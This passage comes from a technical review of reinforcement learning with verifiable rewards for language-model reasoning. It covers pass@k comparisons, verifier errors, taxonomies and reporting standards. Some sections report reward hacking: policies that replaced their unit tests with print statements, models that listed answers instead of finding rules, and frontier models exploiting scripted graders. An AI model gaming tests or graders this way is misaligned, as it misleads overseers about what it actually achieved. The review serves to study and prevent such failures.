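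Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the two-problem example, the base model has a Cover@0.2 of 100% and a Cover@0.8 of zero, while the trained model has 50% on both. If $G(\tau)$ is Cover@τ, then pass@k is a weighted average of it:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

For k = 256, the average threshold under these weights is 1/257, or about 0.4%. Pass@256 therefore gives nearly as much credit for a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts as for one it always solves. The trained models look better at stricter thresholds. On five kinds of problem that differed from those used in training, GRPO raised Cover@0.2 from 14.9% to 22.7% and Cover@0.8 from 1.1% to 12.0%.

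These gains are consistent with the sharpening account, which predicts that training makes a model more reliable. A 20% threshold also discards a sound solution that the model finds once in fifty attempts, and the dispute is about such rare solutions. Guessing cannot easily explain the crossings in programming either, because a model is unlikely to pass a good test suite by chance.

### Requiring valid reasoning

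A more direct remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric that does this, CoT-pass@k, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning. It uses the same estimator, but $c$ counts only samples in which both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

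They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which had been trained from it. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-pass@k the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was especially large on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the base model. The benefit of training was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC, because the base model soon found valid solutions too, and there was no benefit on Minerva.

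Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Their argument matches the earlier calculation with $J$ and treats the answer check as an imperfect verifier of reasoning. Training favours valid reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. But training cannot reinforce reasoning that the policy never samples, so the argument is compatible with sharpening.

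The metric's weak point is its judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wen's team had it assess each solution several times, and the trained model still scored highly when a solution counted only if every assessment was favourable. Repeated assessment removes random errors but not a bias common to every run. If the judge is biased toward long, explicit solutions, for example, it may reject terse but valid ones from the base model every time. Occasional acceptance of flawed reasoning matters less here because it would mostly help the base model at large k.

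Human checks have been small. Yue's team read the solutions to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On AIME 2024, after the team removed problems that were easy to guess, the 7-billion-parameter base model had a valid solution to five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case. The trained model had valid solutions to four of six. On GSM8K, the base model had valid solutions to 24 of 25 problems and the trained model to 23 of 25. These checks show that this base model's rare correct answers often come from valid solutions. They don't contradict the results for the 32-billion-parameter pair, which nobody has checked by hand on a comparable scale.

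### Longer training

Another reply is to accept the metric and attribute the result to the training. In ProRL, Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model so that the policy could keep changing. According to Tu and colleagues, ProRL reports solutions that sampling from the base model did not produce, with the largest gains where the base model had struggled. The AIME 2024 gain of one ProRL model, Nemotron-Research-1.5B, held up when Tu and colleagues re-evaluated it.

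Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave ProRL's models and their base model up to 16,384 attempts per question. The team includes four of ProRL's eight authors. Across mathematics, science, programming, factual questions and puzzles, the second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model solved at least once. Both models solved 2,388.

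The effect of extra attempts on ProRL's lead varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on one attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% on one attempt, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other tasks, including another form of graph colouring, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts.

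Those three tasks are the best evidence for new ability, but format may account for part of the lead. ProRL had trained on this family of puzzles and had learned the answer format the checker accepted. The base model would write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the checker accepted only the right-hand side. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the answer extraction more tolerant, so their comparison is fairer than ProRL's own. They still list better formatting as a possible cause of the remaining gains. They also suggest that the base model may get each step of a puzzle right some of the time but rarely all the steps in one response, and that training may teach it to combine them reliably.

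Some of the losses may also be due to chance. A question that a model solves on average once in 8,192 attempts has only a 63% chance of being solved in a test of that size, so two tests of the same model would disagree on many such questions. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, however, and 175 against 48 is far from equal. Guessing does not explain the imbalance either, since it also appears on three sets of programming problems, where the first ProRL model gained 16 and lost 37.

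### Where the evidence stands in 2026

Newer experiments with ordinary GRPO mostly agree with Yue's. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), the trained model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, and it newly solved 5.4%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

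Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, complicate the picture. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and then generated answers with both models running side by side. The base model wrote the text, except where the two models' preferred next tokens differed. There, at about 4% of positions, the program used the trained model's token. The table gives the share of 120 AIME problems solved:

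| Attempts per problem | Base | Trained | Base with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the combination scored 6.1 points higher than the trained model, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response did not produce this gain. The trained model evidently learned useful choices that its own pass@256 does not reflect, perhaps because its responses had become too similar. The combination's lead over the base model is less certain, since that interval just includes zero. Zhang and colleagues do not take the result as proof that training created new lines of reasoning.

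Other groups changed the training to raise pass@k at large k. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* reports that its method's lead over the base model grows with k, while GRPO in the same experiment fell below the base model at k = 512. Learning only from rejected answers may help because it does not concentrate the policy on the few solutions that happened to succeed.

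In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) address GRPO's inability to learn from a group in which every rollout fails. They give the model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it solves rarely or never. A teacher model then writes solutions to 20 of these, the model imitates them, and GRPO training follows. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base across five models, whereas ordinary training left it 0.5 points below. This shows that a little outside help can extend what a model solves, but not that reward alone can do so, because the teacher supplied solutions the model had not found.

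Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that standard training cannot reach outputs whose initial probability is exactly zero. But a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, as Wu's team points out, so this limit rules out very little. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in ten, the model has for practical purposes gained an ability, though a theorist could call the change sharpening.

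In that practical sense, ordinary GRPO mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve, though they usually lose some rare successes. It also lets them solve a few new problems. Pan and colleagues suggest that these gains occur near the edge of the base model's competence, which fits ProRL's three puzzle tasks. The strongest evidence for a broader improvement is still the CoT-pass@k result, which is based on one pair of models and one automatic judge.

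### Matching the sampling budget

All of these comparisons require both models to have the same number of attempts. In Zhang's table, the trained model's pass@16 is 29 points above the base model's pass@1. The base model gains 21 of those points when it also has 16 attempts, so training accounts for the other 8. Deliberately giving the base model more attempts can be useful, however. Yue's team subtracts the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256 to estimate how much room for sharpening remains. For GRPO the difference was about 44 points, though lucky guesses inflate this estimate.

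Models given the same number of attempts may use different amounts of compute. In Zhang's main experiment, the base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens and the trained model's 6,504, so 256 attempts by the base model produced about as much text as 128 by the trained one. With those numbers of attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 57.1%. When the models are compared at equal token counts, the curves cross at roughly 128 base-model attempts instead of 256. The combined method uses even more compute because it runs both models for every token.

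## Taxonomies and reporting rules for a fair comparison

Giving two models the same number of attempts or tokens removes only one of the differences that can distort a comparison. The table lists where the bias entered in each of the eight cases, how it affected the score and which check exposed it.

| Case | Where the bias entered | Effect on the score | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | Update rule, starting model and baseline score | Large rise on MATH-500, little on AIME 2025 | Other model families, newer problems and a second measurement of the baseline |
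| Rewards a model gives itself | Common or confident answers count as correct | Rise in short runs, often a fall in longer ones | Longer training and comparison with true answers |
| Mathematical answer checkers | Answer extraction and comparison | Slower learning from wrong rejections, plateau or collapse from exploitable acceptances | Rewritten answer keys and a second grader |
| Language models as graders | The judge's verdicts or the rubric's criteria | Rise under the training judge, no gain or a fall elsewhere | Another judge, or judges without the rubric |
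| Unit tests | Missing tests, or tests the policy can edit | Higher training reward, with accuracy unchanged or much lower | Extra tests, and evaluation without access to the test files |
| Update rules | Divisors, clipping and numerical precision | Either direction, usually by a few points | Shared models and data, and longer runs |
| Published gains | Baseline, answer extractor and choice of seed | Mostly upward | One evaluation program for both models, and repeated runs |
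| pass@k | Number of attempts and lucky guesses | Favours the trained model at small k and often the base model at large k | The whole curve, and a check of the reasoning |

In most rows, the check used something not used in training, such as true answers, extra tests, a second judge or newer problems. The training reward alone could not have revealed the bias.

Some of these biases change the model, and others only distort its score. If the baseline was too low or the answer extractor too strict, anyone with the weights can correct the result by evaluating the models again. An exploited judge or an editable test file changes the model itself, and a better evaluation reveals the damage but doesn't undo it. This damage can also take time to appear, so a short training run may not show it.

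### What three taxonomies allow a reader to compare

A taxonomy is most useful when it shows that two papers used the same name for different things. Pan and colleagues divide rewards into rules, learned models and self-rewards, and sort the learned models along three dimensions. Architecture separates graders that output only a score from those that generate text or use the probabilities of words such as "yes". Granularity separates rewards for the final answer from rewards for steps or single tokens. Semantics separates rewards by what the number represents: the correctness of a step, the likelihood that the solution will succeed from there, or a bonus that guides learning without changing which policy is best.

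Papers can easily leave unclear what the label on a reasoning step means. Suppose a developer labels a step by having a model finish the solution eight times, and two attempts reach the right answer. A "hard" rule gives the step a 1 because at least one attempt succeeded, while a "soft" rule gives it 0.25, the share that succeeded. A human annotator who spots a slip in the step would give it a 0. Three process reward models could therefore learn three different labels for the same step.

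Pan and colleagues also list five kinds of bias:

- Credit assignment bias lets high scores for some steps make up for a wrong one.
- Distribution-shift bias appears when a grader scores text unlike its training data.
- Length bias favours long responses.
- Position bias favours a response because of its place in the prompt.
- Faithfulness bias favours a plausible explanation over one that reflects how the model reached its answer.

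These categories suit learned graders, but a wrong answer key, an editable test file or a badly measured baseline fits none of them. The scheme also omits the starting model, the training budget and the evaluation grader.

Gupta and Joshi (October 2026) sort 58 studies by the verifier's errors, the effect on training and the remedy, with a separate branch for rewards that lack a trusted answer key or checker. They trace errors to four sources: the answer key, the extraction of the answer, the checker itself, and any access that lets the policy alter the checker. They call the outcome a plateau if the true reward stalls while the proxy reward rises, and a divergence if the true reward falls while the proxy rises. In a rebound, the policy's attempts to cheat fail and stop, then later resume and succeed.

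These labels let a reader compare the type of outcome across different tasks, but they depend on when training stopped. A delay and a permanently lower score look alike until the slower run catches up or levels off, so Gupta and Joshi had to classify the noisy runs by Rad's group as "delay or lower endpoint". Their taxonomy covers errors in rewards, so it has no category for a faulty update rule or an unequal number of attempts.

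Almost every remedy they list has been tested against only one kind of error, so two remedies reported to work may have solved different problems. Just seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues organises the wider field by reward design, policy optimisation and sampling. This helps a reader notice when a paper changed its sampling as well as its reward. But the categories overlap. For example, GRPO appears both as an update rule and as a form of reward shaping. The survey also groups random rewards with majority voting as unsupervised rewards, although only majority voting carries information about correctness.

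The survey's table of 27 open models gives each model's developer, architecture, size and algorithm, and 16 of the entries list GRPO. It has no columns for starting model, training data, budget or grader, so it shows how popular GRPO is but not whether any two of those 16 results are comparable.

### Whether verifiable rewards prevent hacking

The surveys disagree on how vulnerable rule-based rewards are to hacking. Pan and colleagues rate the risk of hacking as low for rule-based rewards, medium for learned graders and high for self-rewards. Zhang and colleagues describe rule-based rewards as resistant to manipulation. According to Gupta and Joshi, a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal goes further and presents verifiable rewards as effectively eliminating hacking, because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi reject this view.

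A reliable compiler does not guarantee a reliable reward, because the reward usually depends on more than the compiler. The policies that replaced their tests with print statements did not need to exploit a flaw in Python. Even a fixed rule that the policy cannot edit may check the wrong property. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Helff and colleagues on logic problems in which a model should find a general rule that sorts examples into two classes. The checker tested only whether the examples were classified correctly, so some models listed each example's class without finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard problems. A stricter checker, built on logically equivalent versions of the problems, kept the gap between proxy and true reward near zero.

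Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Pan and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2025, and Zhang and colleagues published in September 2025, but many of the controlled experiments on exploited rules and tests date from 2026. One rating for all rule-based rewards is also too coarse, because a low rating is still reasonable when the checker compares a whole number with a correct answer key, as on AIME, but wrong when the policy can edit the tests.

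Exploitation also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a set of tool-using tasks with scripted graders, 13 frontier models exploited the graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Hardening the graders cut the exploitation rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the share of tasks the models completed.

### Two reporting standards

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol with six themes: the verifier, its errors, training, evaluation, label-free rewards and data. Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard that a paper should meet before readers treat a gain in reasoning as reliable. The table compares the two, with an estimate of what each item costs:

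| Item | Gupta and Joshi | Tu and colleagues | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Verifier's version, settings and coverage, plus the evaluation grader | Prompts, dataset versions and filtering rules | A page of documentation |
| Verifier's error rates | Both rates, on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training | – | Several hundred audited responses |
| Test of model judges | Responses designed to fool the judge | Same responses under several judge prompts | More calls to the judge |
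| True reward | Beside the training reward | – | A trusted grader during training |
| Checkpoints | Final and best | – | Almost none |
| Attempts per problem | pass@1 and pass@k | Equal budgets and a curve over k | Many more samples |
| Variation | Seeds or variance | At least three seeds, with a mean and a measure of spread | Low for evaluation seeds, high for training seeds |
| Controls | Random and format rewards, more than one model family | – | More training runs |
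| Contamination | A probe, and benchmarks newer than the model | Probes at several lengths, a search of the training data, one clean benchmark | Low for probes, while the search needs access to the data |
| Unanswered questions | Rate of invalid responses | Rate of unanswered questions, accuracy on shared questions, calibration | Low |
| Breakdown | By problem and category | – | Almost none |
| Label-free rewards | Accuracy of the rewards, not only of the labels | – | True answers |
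| Training data | Audited answer keys, and examples filtered by true reward | – | Expert time or a second checker |

Gupta and Joshi also ask researchers to release their verdicts and code. They advise against using entropy as a sign that training is healthy, citing the study by Chen and colleagues.

The minimum standard and the protocol by Gupta and Joshi differ mainly in who can carry out the checks. An outside group can apply most of the minimum standard to a finished model if its developers release the weights. Much of the protocol concerns what happened during training, which only the original team can record. The minimum standard would detect a model that scores higher because it stopped abstaining, but it could miss a policy that had exploited its training judge.

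Items that seem to match across the two lists can detect different faults. Tu and colleagues propose scoring the same responses under several judge prompts and reporting the spread. A judge that accepts blank answers under every prompt would show no spread, so finding that fault takes the kind of deliberate attack that Gupta and Joshi recommend.

Neither list clearly requires repeated training. Tu and colleagues include the three seeds in their rules for sampling, so evaluating one trained model three times seems to be enough. The lists also don't require papers to report the settings of the update rule, although clipping limits and numerical precision changed several of the results above.

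Tu and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that their standard requires either rewarding instruction following or testing it separately, but they leave this out of their list of requirements.

### What the checks cost

Probing for contamination takes little compute. Testing 500 problems at three lengths takes 1,500 completions per model, whereas scoring them with 32 samples each takes 16,000. A curve over k needs far more samples per problem. Plotting one up to k = 256 on one year of AIME takes about 75 million tokens in total for a Qwen3-4B model before and after training, based on the response lengths that Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules increase the compute needed for evaluation.

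Measuring a verifier's errors takes a moderate amount of work. If auditors check $n_w$ wrong and $n_c$ correct responses, the standard error of the estimated $J$ is

$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat J)=\sqrt{\frac{\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{n_w}+\frac{\rho^-(1-\rho^-)}{n_c}}$$

For the language-model verifier that Cai's team measured, an audit of 200 correct and 200 wrong responses would give a $J$ of 0.50 with a 95% interval of about ±0.08. The audit can still miss a rare error. If none of the 200 wrong responses earns a reward, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Training may amplify an error that rare if the policy can learn to trigger it.

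Auditors should measure the error rates again at the end of training because they can change. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, so it shows only that a similar change could occur as a policy improves.

Extra training runs cost the most. Three seeds, three rewards (correct, random and format) and two model families make 18 runs. At $42 per run, the price of the small project Raschka describes, they would cost $756. At $202,000 per run, the price of R1-Zero, they would cost $3.6 million. A large developer might run the controls on a small model instead, but the effects could differ at full scale.

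Gupta and Joshi report that an automated process repaired the tests for 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks at a cost of $3.60. Open-ended tasks have no exact answer, so their true reward is harder to provide. A stronger judge with the same flawed rubric would repeat the rubric's error, as happened in the medical experiment by Mahmoud's group.

### One form for two studies of random rewards

The two standards can be combined into a form that a reader fills in for each pair of results. The version below adds the exact reward rule and the update settings, and leaves out calibration because the two studies disagree about accuracy. It covers their main experiments on random rewards:

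| Field | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes |
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR | Yes |
| Reward rule | 1 with probability 0.5, so J = 0 | 1 with probability 0.5, so J = 0 | Yes |
| Update rule | GRPO, 16 rollouts per prompt, ε = 0.2, no KL penalty | GRPO, 16 rollouts per prompt, ε = 0.2, no KL penalty | Yes, on paper |
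| Updates per batch | Eight, each on 128 rollouts | Batch size of 128, no unit in the main text | Unclear |
| Prompt and software | Their own set-up | The verl training library and its default prompt | No |
| Reported result | 49.4% before training, 70.8% after 300 steps | Curves for single runs, average percentage improvement over six runs | No |
| Benchmarks | MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and 2025 | Mainly MATH-500 | Partly |
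| Other models | Eight, including OLMo and Llama | A distilled Llama, a smaller Qwen and the larger QwQ-32B | Partly |
| Effect of clipping | Steady gain with it, erratic results without | Some declines with it, frequent gains without | Opposite |

The reward rule needs its own field because rewards with similar names can work differently. Wu and colleagues tested two rules that reward wrong answers. The first rewards every wrong answer, and the second, like the "incorrect" reward that Shao and colleagues used, rewards only the most common one. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, three share a wrong answer, and the other three are wrong in different ways. The correct rollouts get an advantage of −1.73 under the first rule and −0.77 under the second, which also gives −0.77 to the three scattered wrong answers. The first rule therefore discourages correct answers much more strongly.

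The prompt is the most serious obstacle to comparing the two studies. In Spurious Rewards, a meaningless prompt raised the untrained model's score almost as much as random rewards did. If verl's prompt also suits the model better, Chen and colleagues started from a higher score and had less to gain. Scoring the untrained model with both prompts would settle this without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the base model's score with a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add. The form could therefore include the untrained model's best score from prompting alone.

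The number of updates per batch matters because clipping cannot affect the first one. Chen and colleagues observed some clipping, which suggests that they made more than one update per batch, but we can't tell from this how many. The batch size of 128 could mean 128 rollouts per update, as in the original study, or 128 prompts, which would make 2,048 rollouts.

The row for the update rule is also less certain than it looks. Chen and colleagues' printed GRPO formula sums the token scores without dividing by response length, but the software may compute something else.

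Because of these differences, the 21.4-point gain and the six-run average are not directly comparable. The effect of clipping is easier to compare because each team ran its own set-up with and without it. A different prompt cannot by itself explain why removing clipping helped in one study and caused erratic results in the other, but it could change how clipping affects the policy. Four sets of runs, using each prompt with and without clipping, would test whether it does.

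The form also helps with comparisons within one paper. Chen and colleagues allowed their distilled Llama model up to 8,192 tokens per response but used 4,096 in their calculation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the two models differed in token limit as well as family. Without clipping, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 as the updates grew out of control. Reporting only the best checkpoint would have shown an 11-point gain and left out the later drop.

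### Forty-four of 46 studies used Qwen

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Some of these also trained other models, so their findings may not apply only to Qwen. But a peculiarity of the Qwen models could affect nearly all of the studies, so their results are not fully independent.

Using a different Qwen model does not necessarily remove the problem. When Tu and colleagues supplied the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-32B answered 60.0% correctly and Qwen3-14B-Base 58.2%. On AIME 2025, the figures were 3.3% and 0%. The Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama at completing factual questions outside mathematics, so a general ability to complete text probably does not explain their MATH-500 scores.

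Adding a second model family is a better control, but a family's name is mostly a proxy for its training data. Zhang and colleagues describe work in which further mid-training on mathematics and worked solutions made Llama models respond much better to reinforcement learning, narrowing the gap with Qwen. This agrees with Mao's experiments on two copies of the same OLMo model. Two families with similar training data could therefore share a bias, and a model with published training data is a more informative control than one chosen only because it belongs to a different family.

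The evidence is narrow in other ways. Gupta and Joshi note that the trained policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, most tasks are mathematical, and several central results depend on one seed or one pair of policy and judge. They found audits of the checks used for agents, but no studies of how errors in those checks affect training.

### Correcting a score and changing practice

Filling in a form can show that two gains are not comparable, but it cannot convert one into the other. Gupta and Joshi accept this limit and compare "directions and regimes, not effect sizes". Correcting a score requires the evaluation grader's error rates. If the true accuracy is $s$, the measured score is

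$$m=\rho^++Js,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{m-\rho^+}{J}$$

Suppose a model's score rises from 50% to 70% during training. Before training, the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, so the true accuracy is 47.1%. After training, it accepts 30% of wrong answers and still rejects 5% of correct ones, so the true accuracy is 61.5%. The true gain is 14.5 points, not 20. Correcting both scores with the initial error rates would give a gain of 23.5 points, so a correction based on one audit can be less accurate than no correction. Gupta and Joshi ask for the verifier's error rates before and after training, but only for the identity of the evaluation grader. Tu and colleagues don't ask for error rates for either the verifier or the evaluation grader.

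There is little evidence that reporting rules change what researchers do. The protocol by Gupta and Joshi is only two months old. Some papers from 2026 repeat training with several seeds, but that does not show that a published standard influenced them. A better test would be to count how many papers report each item before and after a conference requires it.

Some rules are also hard to follow. Tu and colleagues ask researchers to search the training data for benchmark problems when the data are available, but did not do so in their own study because it required additional infrastructure and data access.
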